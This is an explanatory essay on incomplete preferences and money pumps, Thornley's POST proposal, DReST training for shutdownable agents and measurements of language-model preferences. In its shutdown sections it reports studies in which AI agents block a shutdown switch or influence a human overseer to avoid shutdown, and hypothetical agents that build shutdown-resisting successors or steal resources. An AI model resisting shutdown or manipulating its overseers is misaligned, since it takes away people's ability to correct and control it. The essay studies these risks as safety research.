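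Some theorems derive conditions on preferences from the absence of money pumps. For example, suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any state of the world to any other. If no cycle of moves loses it money, it can't be willing to pay to move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. This theorem rules out only cycles, and because it assumes a price for every move, it doesn't cover agents that find some options incomparable.

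Part of the dispute is therefore about what "coherence theorem" means. If it means a result that derives some condition on preferences from the absence of losses, then coherence theorems exist. But none of the usual examples derives completeness, which an agent's preferences must satisfy for a single expected-utility function to represent them.

### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links dominated policies directly to expected utility. Suppose the drinks robot doesn't know whether the milk is fresh. Making cappuccino has utility 1 if the milk is fresh and 0 if it is sour, written as (1, 0). Black coffee is (0.7, 0.7), and making nothing is (0, 0). The robot can also choose at random, which gives points on the lines between these three.

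A policy is dominated here if another does at least as well in every state and better in some state. By the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every state a positive chance. Making nothing is dominated, but black coffee isn't, so a straight line can separate black coffee from every point that would dominate it. The slope of that line corresponds to a probability for each state. For example, black coffee maximises expected utility if the chance of fresh milk is at most 0.7.

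Defenders of the coherence argument combine this theorem with money pumps. They would exploit an agent with cyclic preferences in the usual way. If the agent found two options incomparable, they would swap one for the other in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, since the agent would have no preference against the swap. The theorem would then apply to any agent that avoided these losses.

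This argument has a gap because the proof needs one number for each policy in each state, and an agent has such numbers only if its preferences are complete. The swaps are supposed to establish completeness, but an agent with no preference between two drinks doesn't have to accept every offer to exchange them. It can accept the tea and refuse the plain coffee. Defenders of the argument add that an agent also loses when it passes up a free gain, as in the second pump, but an agent that plans ahead takes that gain.

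Still, as with the evening drinks, every undominated plan is best under some weighting of enjoyment and sleep if the robot can randomise. Someone who watches the robot carry out one such plan can therefore describe the robot as maximising a utility function. But the weights come from the plan, and a different undominated plan would give different weights, so the theorem doesn't show that Sam's preferences contain an exchange rate between enjoyment and sleep.

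### Remembering what was turned down

The simplest way for an agent to avoid the first pump is never to choose an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. The robot turned down coffee with a biscuit when it took the tea, so it refuses the plain coffee.

An agent can follow the rule "never choose an option worse than one you turned down" without acting against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its later choices. Suppose it turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If both were worse than X, it would have foreseen this and kept X, so at least one is not worse. Now suppose the rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity X would be better than both, which we have just ruled out. So the agent does not prefer Y to Z, and taking Z does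 not go against its preferences.

On its own, the rule covers only the first pump. It applies to options the agent has already rejected, but in the second pump the agent loses an option it hasn't reached yet. Under a stronger rule that covers both, the agent rejects any plan if another available plan leads to something it strictly prefers, and chooses freely among the rest. If it then sticks to the plan it chose, it won't end up with something worse than it could have had.

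The main objection is that the past shouldn't matter. Gustafsson assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the robot holds the tea, it can no longer get the coffee with a biscuit, so having had it earlier should make no difference. If this principle is correct, a rational agent can't rely on a memory of rejected options, and it remains vulnerable to the first pump.

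The principle is more convincing for cyclic preferences than for incomplete ones. To avoid a money pump, an agent with cyclic preferences would sometimes have to stick to a plan that it strictly preferred to abandon. The robot has no such conflict, because it uses its memory only to make choices that its preferences leave open, such as the one between tea and plain coffee.

Gustafsson asks which preferences are rational, and Decision-Tree Separability is a claim about rationality. People in AI safety, however, use the argument to predict what capable agents will be like. An agent that follows the rule doesn't lose anything, even if a philosopher would think it has a bad reason for refusing the plain coffee.

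### Offers the agent cannot foresee

Real agents rarely know exactly which trades are coming. Suppose the robot can swap plain coffee for tea, and there is then an even chance that someone will offer coffee with a biscuit for the tea. If the robot takes the tea and accepts the later offer whenever it is made, Sam's scores average 1.6 for enjoyment and 1.5 for sleep. If it keeps the plain coffee, the scores are 3 and 0. The two plans are incomparable, so keeping the coffee is not dominated.

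A critic could compare the plans case by case instead. If the later offer comes, swapping gives Sam coffee with a biscuit, which is better than plain coffee. If it doesn't, swapping gives Sam tea, which is incomparable to plain coffee. Swapping is therefore sometimes better and never worse, so the critic might conclude that the robot should always swap.

But this principle leads to cycles. Suppose Sam draws one of three cards at random, and the robot can choose among three ways of assigning drinks to the cards:

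| Plan | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | coffee with biscuit | tea | plain coffee |
| Y | plain coffee | coffee with biscuit | tea |
| Z | tea | plain coffee | coffee with biscuit |

Plan X gives a better drink than plan Y on card 1, and on the other cards the two drinks are incomparable. By the critic's principle, the robot should therefore prefer X to Y. Likewise, it should prefer Y to Z because of card 2, and Z to X because of card 3. Yet all three plans give the same one-in-three chance of each drink. The principle, which was supposed to protect the robot from losses, would create a money pump in which the robot pays to swap X for Z, Z for Y, and Y for X again.

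A weaker principle is safe, namely that an agent should prefer one plan to another if it gives something at least as good in every case and better in some case. This doesn't require the robot to swap, because tea is not at least as good as plain coffee. Philosophers are still working out how agents with incomplete preferences should compare gambles. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines stochastic dominance, a principle that can rationally require an agent to prefer one gamble to another because of the chances each offers.

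### Contracts between subagents

Wentworth once used subagents to argue that incomplete preferences need not be a defect. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the subagents would gain by making a contract that would complete their preferences.

John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
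| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive random offers to replace their pizza, and each can veto any swap. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Under a contract in which each gives up his veto over one of these swaps, their joint preferences form a complete order, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

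A simplified case shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that half the time David and John have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. With the contract, they have anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2.

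The contract can hurt one of them if one case comes up more often than the other. Suppose the mushroom case comes up 20% of the time and the anchovy case 80%. David's average is 2.6 with the vetoes but only 2.2 with the contract, because they now lose anchovy much more often than they gain it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If David gives up his veto with a probability of only one quarter, they gain and lose anchovy equally often, so the only overall change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom 20% of the time. This raises David's average from 2.6 to 2.8 and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

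The general argument works the same way. Suppose a system prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. With some probability it adds a preference for C over A, and with another probability it adds a preference for B over C. It can choose these probabilities so that C comes up as often as before, and the only net change is that it gets B instead of A more often. The system can keep making such improvements until having no preference works like a tie. The options then fall into groups that the system ranks completely, so it can number the groups and use the numbers as utilities.

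Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. The subagents look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. With more foresight, they might accept a mushroom pizza just to exchange it later with a vegetarian who has sausage, and the value of holding mushroom would then depend on the time left and on what they learned about the market. The subagents might also disagree about which offers are likely, and there may then be no set of probabilities they would both accept. Wentworth and Lorell suggest committing to a policy rather than a fixed set of preferences, and perhaps adding bets or insurance.

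The argument shows that a myopic veto wastes opportunities, but contracts are not the only remedy. John and David could compare whole policies by their average results, as the robot had to do with the two cafés. They would both prefer accepting both swaps in the even case and the random version in the uneven case. They can find these policies without agreeing on how much of David's utility is worth one unit of John's. The policy they choose fits a complete order of toppings in this task, but with other offers they could choose a policy that fits a different order.

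The argument has more force if a designer, or a process such as evolution or machine-learning training, sets the preferences of an agent that will itself be myopic. The designer can then gain by completing the agent's preferences in advance, but only if some opportunities are more likely than others. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B. In half of all cases, choosing B would later let it get A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other half, choosing A would later let it get B+, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, the chance of a mistake is

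$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5,$$

whatever $p$ is, so fixing a preference doesn't help. If the first kind of case comes up 60% of the time, an agent that always chooses B will make a mistake 40% of the time. To do better than that, it needs foresight.

A defender of the contract argument could reply that small decision problems like these leave out most of the trades a real agent might meet. With enough different opportunities, their probabilities would rarely balance, and an agent would nearly always gain something by completing its preferences. This seems plausible for myopic agents. For an agent that plans ahead, a complex world makes good planning harder, but complexity alone doesn't rule out an undominated policy.

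### A rule for agents that plan

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, partly a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, turns the rule about rejected options into a general theory. Under its rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers at each point the plans that are acceptable from there on and excludes any that were strictly dominated earlier. It may follow any plan that remains.

The agent decides which plans are acceptable in two steps. It first discards every plan that is strictly worse than another, then any plan that ties with one it has already discarded. In the first pump, tea and plain coffee are both acceptable once the robot has the tea. But the plan that ends with plain coffee is worse than keeping the coffee with a biscuit, so the rule excludes that plan.

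Petersen's results don't require preferences to be transitive. They need only the weaker condition that no cycle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference. Even a myopic agent that meets this condition can't be forced into a money pump when it knows what its actions will do. It can still end up in one by choosing badly between incomparable options, but Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents that.

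When the result of every action is certain, a naive planner that follows the rule can reach any outcome that was acceptable at the start, and no others. With chance involved, this guarantee holds as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. That condition fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction. Even then, an agent can follow the rule safely if it works backwards from its predicted later choices. Without the rule, working backwards isn't enough, because an agent that compares plans step by step can still miss that one of them was dominated at the start.

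These results show that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated plans. They apply to decision trees of any finite size, but assume the agent can represent the tree and compare its plans. As the café example showed, the number of plans can grow exponentially, so a real planner might only be able to approximate the rule.

### Whether the agent drifts towards completeness

Critics object that the rule protects the agent by gradually completing its preferences. Once the robot has given up coffee with a biscuit for tea, it will refuse to trade the tea for plain coffee, as if it preferred tea. Each such choice could fill another gap in its preferences, until the robot behaves like an expected-utility maximiser.

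*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen if the agent knows its options from the start. In its example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, you can predict that it will eat hay, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay. Both plans were acceptable at the start, and the mule is carrying out the one it happened to pick.

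Critics reply that this only means the agent completes its preferences at the start. Once it picks a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan, and that may be all that matters to someone who has to deal with it. The two sides are asking different questions. You can treat the agent as a utility maximiser to predict the rest of one run, but not to predict what it will do when it faces the same choice afresh, because it may pick a different plan.

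Unforeseen options raise a harder problem. Suppose the robot takes the tea, believing this is its last decision, and then someone offers it plain coffee. Under an extended version of the rule, it must keep the tea, even though the two are incomparable and it would otherwise have been free to choose either. Petersen proves that this can't happen if the decision tree grows but contains no new outcomes.

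New outcomes can close some gaps in an agent's preferences, but under certain assumptions others always remain. Suppose the outcomes divide into classes, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none in different classes. For example, there would be two classes if Sam could rank coffees against each other and teas against each other, but never a coffee against a tea. Sam could then still choose either the best coffee or the best tea, however many unforeseen offers came. In general, the number of outcomes the agent could still choose is at least the number of classes.

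This result covers only trees without chance events, and it assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if Sam can compare X with Y and Y with Z, Sam can compare X with Z. Sam's preferences violate this assumption if the menu includes salt water, because Sam prefers both coffee and tea to salt water but can't compare coffee with tea. Most partial orders with a common worst outcome violate it in the same way, so it remains unclear how much an agent with realistic preferences would drift when it keeps encountering options it didn't expect.

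### Undominated choices without a single utility function

An agent can avoid every dominated plan and still have preferences that no single utility function represents. Suppose the robot makes a new choice each day. When plain coffee, coffee with a biscuit and tea are all available, it never picks plain coffee, but it picks coffee with a biscuit on some days and tea on others. When there are no biscuits, it sometimes picks plain coffee and sometimes tea.

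Although each day taken alone fits some utility function, no single function fits all the days, for the same reason that the small-improvement test rules out a tie.

Because of the same gap, the robot can refuse to pay anything to turn a chance of tea into an equal chance of plain coffee, or the reverse. It can also refuse to pay for either change when the coffee comes with a biscuit. An expected-utility maximiser that prefers coffee with a biscuit to plain coffee would pay some small amount for at least one of these changes. Some proposals for agents that allow people to shut them down rely on this difference.

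The drawback is that the robot's choices depend on its past. Suppose two robots both have tea, and someone offers each of them plain coffee. One gave up coffee with a biscuit to get the tea, so it must refuse. The other started with tea, so it may accept, even though both robots have the same preferences and remaining options. A robot with a fixed utility function over drinks would not need to remember its past swaps. But if a robot with incomplete preferences lost its memory between the two swaps, it would again be vulnerable to the first money pump.

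The robot could store just one number, a random weight for enjoyment that it draws at the start and uses for the whole run. With positive weights on both enjoyment and sleep, it would never follow a dominated plan. But it would be an expected-utility maximiser for that run, and it would never choose Sam's decaf when ordinary coffee and tea were available.

Some critics take this as a reason to expect agents to have complete preferences. They argue that, given a capable agent with incomplete preferences, it is usually easy to construct a similarly capable one with complete preferences, which is often simpler because it doesn't need a special rule for gaps. This may be a good reason to think that designers or training processes will tend to produce agents with complete preferences. But the argument is about simplicity, and an agent with incomplete preferences that keeps track of its plan loses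 nothing by being more complicated, apart from the extra memory and computation it uses.

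## Agents trained to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed making an AI agent's preferences incomplete so that people can always switch it off. The agent ranks two trajectories only if it shuts down after the same number of steps in both.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem of Thornley's that shows why this is hard. The agent can leave the button alone, try to block it, or press it. Let $U$ be the lottery it expects if nobody presses the button and $P$ the lottery it expects if somebody does. Each action gives a mixture of the two. Blocking raises the chance of $U$, and pressing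 raises the chance of $P$. An agent that prefers $U$ will block the button, and one that prefers $P$ will press it.

The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what other options are available. The agent must prefer a higher chance of a lottery it prefers, and must be indifferent to shifts of probability between lotteries it considers equally good. It must also plan by backward induction and have no intrinsic aversion to tampering with the button.

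The agent lacks a reason to interfere only if it has no preference between the lotteries $U$ and $P$. If its preferences are complete, it must then be exactly indifferent between them, and the slightest improvement to either creates a preference. A designer would have to keep the two exactly equal in value in every situation. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, $U$ and $P$ can be incomparable, and the agent can still have no preference after one of them improves.

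### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires that an agent have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves around a small grid and shuts down after two steps, unless it steps on a button that delays shutdown by one step. Without the button it can reach a coin worth 2, and with the button it can reach a coin worth 4. An agent that satisfies POST prefers a short trajectory that collects the coin worth 2 to a short one that doesn't, and a long trajectory that collects the coin worth 4 to a long one that collects less. It has no preference between the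 short trajectory worth 2 and the long one worth 4.

Raising the short trajectory's coin from 2 to 3 would make an indifferent agent prefer that trajectory. Under POST, the agent would still have no preference, even if the coin were worth 1,000. Sam, who has no preference between coffee and tea, would prefer the coffee if somebody put enough salt in the tea. But no improvement or worsening would make the POST agent prefer one of two trajectories with different lengths. The relation is still transitive, because no chain of preferences leads from one length to another.

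Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. When the results of its actions are certain, an agent with preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST) therefore picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length.

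### From the pattern to neutrality

This seems to imply that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that, outside a toy world, no action determines the trajectory's length with certainty. The agent might still be shut down early if it blocks the button, and might keep running if it leaves the button alone. It is therefore choosing between two lotteries over the same possible lengths, and POST alone doesn't rank them.

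The further principle is that an agent with no preference between several lotteries won't accept something worse just to change their probabilities. For example, if a machine dispenses coffee or tea at random and Sam has no preference between them, Sam wouldn't pay ten cents to make coffee more likely.

To apply this to shutdown, split each lottery by length:

$$X = \sum_l p_l X_l, \qquad Y = \sum_l q_l Y_l.$$

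Here $X_l$ is what $X$ gives if the agent shuts down at length $l$, and $p_l$ and $q_l$ are the probabilities of that length under $X$ and $Y$. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, POST extends from trajectories to lotteries, so the agent has no preference between parts of different lengths. Suppose $X_l \succsim Y_l$ for every length and $X_l \succ Y_l$ for at least one. The agent then prefers $X$, whatever the $p_l$ and $q_l$ are, because $Y$ only shifts probability between parts that the agent doesn't rank, which can't make up for being worse at some length. This property is called neutrality, and it means that the agent never accepts something worse to change when it shuts down.

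Suppose Sam may switch the drinks robot off at noon, and the robot can spend part of the morning blocking the switch:

| | Off at noon | Runs until evening | Average drinks served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 drinks (90% of the time) | 6 drinks (10%) | 2.4 |
| Block the switch | 1 drink (10%) | 5 drinks (90%) | 4.6 |

A robot that maximised the expected number of drinks would block the switch. A neutral robot leaves it alone, because doing so yields one more drink than blocking at each trajectory length (2 rather than 1, and 6 rather than 5). The argument works only because blocking reduces the number of drinks at each length. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computation that the agent could have used for its goals.

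Neutrality is silent when one option is better at one length and worse at another. Suppose the robot can serve one drink this morning, or mend the coffee grinder and serve three this afternoon if it is still on. With further assumptions, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms within each length, Thornley derives a stronger rule that ranks lotteries by

$$\sum_l u(X \mid l),$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ given length $l$. If a drink counts equally at both lengths, serving now scores $1 + 1 = 2$ and mending the grinder scores $0 + 3 = 3$, so the robot mends the grinder. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the sum. The agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. Its preferences between the options it will actually face are then complete. The gaps matter indirectly, because they are the reason the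 agent ignores those probabilities.

### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary training rewards whichever length earns more, so it teaches the agent to prefer that length. Thornley and colleagues use a scheme called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of rounds in the same environment. In round $i$, the reward for a coin of value $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

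The number $m$ is the most the agent could have collected at the length it chose, so 2 out of 2 on a short trajectory earns as much as 4 out of 4 on a long one. There are $k$ lengths to choose from, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The exponent measures how much more the agent has chosen this length than it would have under an even split.

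With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, repeating the first round's length in the second round multiplies the reward by $0.9^{0.5}$, or about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't, because the rounds look identical and it has no memory of earlier ones. It can only choose the long trajectory with some fixed probability $p$. It then repeats its first choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward over two or more rounds chooses each length with equal probability and does as well as possible at each.

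The usefulness score is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The neutrality score is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length, $-\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l$. With two lengths, this ranges from 0 if the agent always picks the same one to 1 if it picks each equally often.

### The experiments

The 2024 experiments used simple agents that store a separate set of action probabilities for each situation. In the main gridworld, an agent had four steps to collect coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and could press a button to get four more steps. It trained for 131,072 rounds, in groups of 64. Thornley and colleagues compared these agents with default agents, which earned the plain value of each coin. The DReST agents learned to be useful and neutral, and they needed few extra rounds to learn to collect coins well. But each agent trained in only one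 gridworld, so the experiments didn't test whether the behaviour carries over to new ones.

Cullen and colleagues tested this by training neural networks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They used 976 gridworlds for training and 200 others for testing. The DReST agents were less useful than the default agents on the training gridworlds but more useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training set.

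The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt offered a better and a worse option at each of two lengths. After training on 2,048 prompts, the models answered 500 new prompts about other kinds of tasks.

| Agent | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
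| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.999 |

These scores measure POST, which the reward targets. A more important test is whether the models also refuse to accept lower scores in order to delay shutdown, which they had not practised. In a second set of 500 prompts, they could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. This trade always raised the overall expected score. Before training, Qwen accepted it with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training lowered Qwen's figure to 0.30 and Llama's to 0.23. Accepting was the most likely answer on more than half of the prompts for each model before training, and on fewer than 1% for Qwen and none for Llama afterwards.

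This is a large change, but neutrality requires a probability of zero. On the behavioural definition, a model that pays 30% of the time has no preference between paying and not paying, whereas it is supposed to prefer not paying. The training did more than make the models choose at random, since Llama's probability of paying started below one half and fell further. An earlier test was less conclusive. When a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown, the default model did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from random choice.

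When delaying shutdown improved the score at every length, Qwen favoured the delay, as a neutral agent should. Llama became reluctant to delay shutdown even in this case, so it may have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown.

### Whether random choice shows a missing preference

Under the behavioural definition, an agent that chooses randomly between two options has no preference between them. The definition doesn't distinguish a gap in the preference order from an exact tie, but the experiments give some evidence of a gap. Cullen and colleagues varied the coin values from prompt to prompt, and the smaller model still split its choices almost evenly on prompts it had not seen. If its choices had reflected a tie at one pair of values, it should have had a preference at most other pairs.

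Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the agent values reward and has complete preferences about it. DReST rewards the agent for varying its choices, so such an agent would also choose at random, just as a goalkeeper dives left and right unpredictably to save more shots. It could behave differently once varying its choices was no longer rewarded. The tests of whether the model would give something up to delay shutdown are some evidence against this explanation, because the training never rewarded the behaviour they measure. But these tests are multiple-choice questions, in which the model has nothing of its own to lose.

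A critic of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley's online essay presenting an earlier version of the proposal, doubts that training can instil preferences of this kind. Thornley replies that POST is easier to instil than good values, because trainers can see how long a trajectory was and so reward the behaviour accurately, and because a simple condition should carry over better to new situations. Cullen and colleagues list this as a hypothesis still to test.

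### Further training and deliberation

Later training could remove this neutrality. The default agents scored 0 for neutrality after ordinary training, so a DReST agent that was then trained only to collect coins would presumably start to favour one length. A developer would have to keep the DReST discount in any later training where the agent can affect when it shuts down.

An agent might also complete its own preferences to protect itself from money pumps, but it doesn't need to if it can remember its plan and stick to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that some preference gaps persist even when unforeseen options arise, if outcomes divide into separately ranked classes. POST meets this condition if the agent ranks all trajectories of the same length, because each length then forms a class. The result covers only choices that don't involve chance.

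Sticking to a plan can itself cause trouble once chance is involved. Suppose the table above describes the robot's ordinary days, which are half of all days. On the other days Sam expects visitors. Half the time they come, and the robot serves ten drinks before Sam switches it off at noon. Otherwise it waits until evening and serves none. The robot decides what to do on ordinary days before it knows which kind of day it is:

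| Plan for ordinary days | Average drinks if off at noon | Average drinks if on until evening |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Block the switch | 8.5 | 3.2 |

Blocking is now better on average at both lengths, so neutrality requires the robot to plan to block. But once the robot learns that the day is ordinary, neutrality requires it to leave the switch alone. Blocking raises both averages by moving ordinary days from the noon group, where they lower the average, to the evening group, where they raise it. It doesn't make any day better at either length. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

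So neutrality violates weak independence, the condition that lets a planner find a policy that is best both at the start and later on. A robot that decides afresh each day allows the shutdown, while one that keeps to its original plan resists it. Thornley discusses a related case, in which an agent that resists shutdown and survives takes this as evidence of its power. He expects such evidence to matter less as the agent learns more about itself. But a robot that plans before it knows what kind of day it is would still face the reversal.

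The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. The critic of *The Shutdown Problem* argues that it would do this openly, because it plans for the case in which nobody stops it. A researcher who co-wrote *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST doesn't guarantee otherwise. He points out that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was building, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

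Another possible problem, raised in the discussion of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, is that an AI's world model might not contain a concept like "shutdown button". The agent could then be neutral about something that coincided with shutdown in training but not afterwards.

### Whether the agent stays useful

Thorstad argues that the design sacrifices too much performance. In his example, an agent has two steps in which to collect two coins, and pressing a button adds three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, but a neutral one presses it only half the time. The loss has no upper limit. If the short trajectory is worth 1 and the long one 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and still has a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares policies only within each trajectory length.

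Thorstad compares this to arguing against paying taxes on the grounds that, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. The argument leaves out that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores the effect of its actions on how long it will run.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They reply that a deployed agent wouldn't choose randomly between lengths. It would follow the stronger rule and could still invest for the long term, as the robot did with the grinder. It could also spend resources to avoid damage, because only an actual shutdown signal counts towards the length. This answers the objection about random choice, but the agent would still refuse to spend resources on extra running time that its users wanted.

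A neutral agent can also be reckless. Suppose the robot can serve one drink with its own milk or two with milk it steals from next door, and stealing makes Sam almost certain to switch it off at noon. If it stays on, it will serve 100 more drinks either way. It steals the milk because stealing lets it serve more drinks both if it is switched off at noon (2 rather than 1) and if it stays on (102 rather than 101). Thornley replies that Sam can switch the robot off and retrain it to care about not stealing. Retraining works for stolen milk, but not for a mistake that does serious harm before anyone can react.

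Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad thinks the theorem leaves out an important case, that of an agent that cares about people's preferences. Such an agent may want to shut down when asked, because the request is evidence that continuing could be harmful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also studies a robot that aims to satisfy human preferences and receives shutdown instructions. Thornley intends POST for agents that have failed to learn such values. POST places almost no restriction on how an agent ranks trajectories of the same length, so even an agent that cared only about paperclips could satisfy it.

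## Preferences that hold with a probability, and uncertainty about one's own values

Thornley and colleagues treat an agent that chooses randomly between two options as having no preference between them. But choices can vary for other reasons, and "coffee is preferred to tea with probability 0.7" can mean at least three things. Sam might pick coffee 70% of the time when both are on offer. Or 70% of the people in Sam's office might prefer coffee. Or the robot might be 70% sure that Sam's utility function ranks coffee above tea.

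A planner should respond differently in each case. If Sam picks tea only by mistake, the robot should always serve coffee. If the robot has to make one drink for the whole office, any choice will disappoint somebody. If the robot is unsure what Sam wants, it can ask.

### Random utility models

A random utility model assumes that an agent's utilities fluctuate and that the agent picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. In Louis Thurstone's version, the utility of each option $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, independently of the others. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

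$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If coffee has mean 1, tea has mean 0 and both have standard deviation 1, Sam picks coffee 76% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model uses a simpler formula:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}.$$

The odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ are $e^{u(x)-u(y)}$, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If Sam picks coffee over tea with odds of 3 to 1, and tea over water with odds of 2 to 1, the model predicts odds of 6 to 1 for coffee over water.

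Both models infer the size of a utility difference from how consistently the agent chooses, so the result need not be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Sam might always choose coffee with a biscuit over plain coffee, which implies a huge utility difference in the Bradley–Terry model, and still refuse to risk much for the biscuit.

Probabilistic preferences can satisfy several forms of transitivity, some stronger than others. Suppose an agent picks A over B with probability $p$ and B over C with probability $q$, where $p$ and $q$ are both at least one half.

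- Weak stochastic transitivity: it picks A over C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: it picks A over C at least as often as the smaller of $p$ and $q$.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: it picks A over C at least as often as the larger of $p$ and $q$.

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, and so does Thurstone's if every option has the same standard deviation. If the standard deviations differ, Thurstone's model guarantees only the moderate one.

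The strong condition fails in a probabilistic version of the small-improvement test. Suppose Sam always picks coffee with a biscuit over plain coffee, and picks plain coffee over tea half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires Sam always to pick coffee with a biscuit over tea, but adding the biscuit might only raise the chance of picking coffee from 50% to 55%. Thurstone's model can fit this if tea's utility fluctuates a lot and the coffees' utilities hardly at all. But no choice of standard deviations will work if Sam also always picks tea with a biscuit over plain tea, yet picks it over plain coffee only 55% of the time. The utilities of the two coffees would have to rise and fall together, as would those of the two teas, and the model's independence assumption rules this out.

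### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstone's model to the answers of 23 language models. Each question asked which of two states of the world the language model would prefer. The states came from a set of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The language model could reply only "A" or "B". In most experiments it answered each prompt ten times, and the options appeared in both orders.

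Larger models gave more consistent answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices better. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each pair. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries. The larger the model, the closer a lottery's fitted utility came to the expected utility of its outcomes, which is evidence that the fitted utilities measure more than consistency.

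The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for it, but they make the model choose even if it has a gap in its preferences, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor values them equally. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often chose the option labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders of the options turns such a habit into a 50% preference, which could equally be a tie or a gap.

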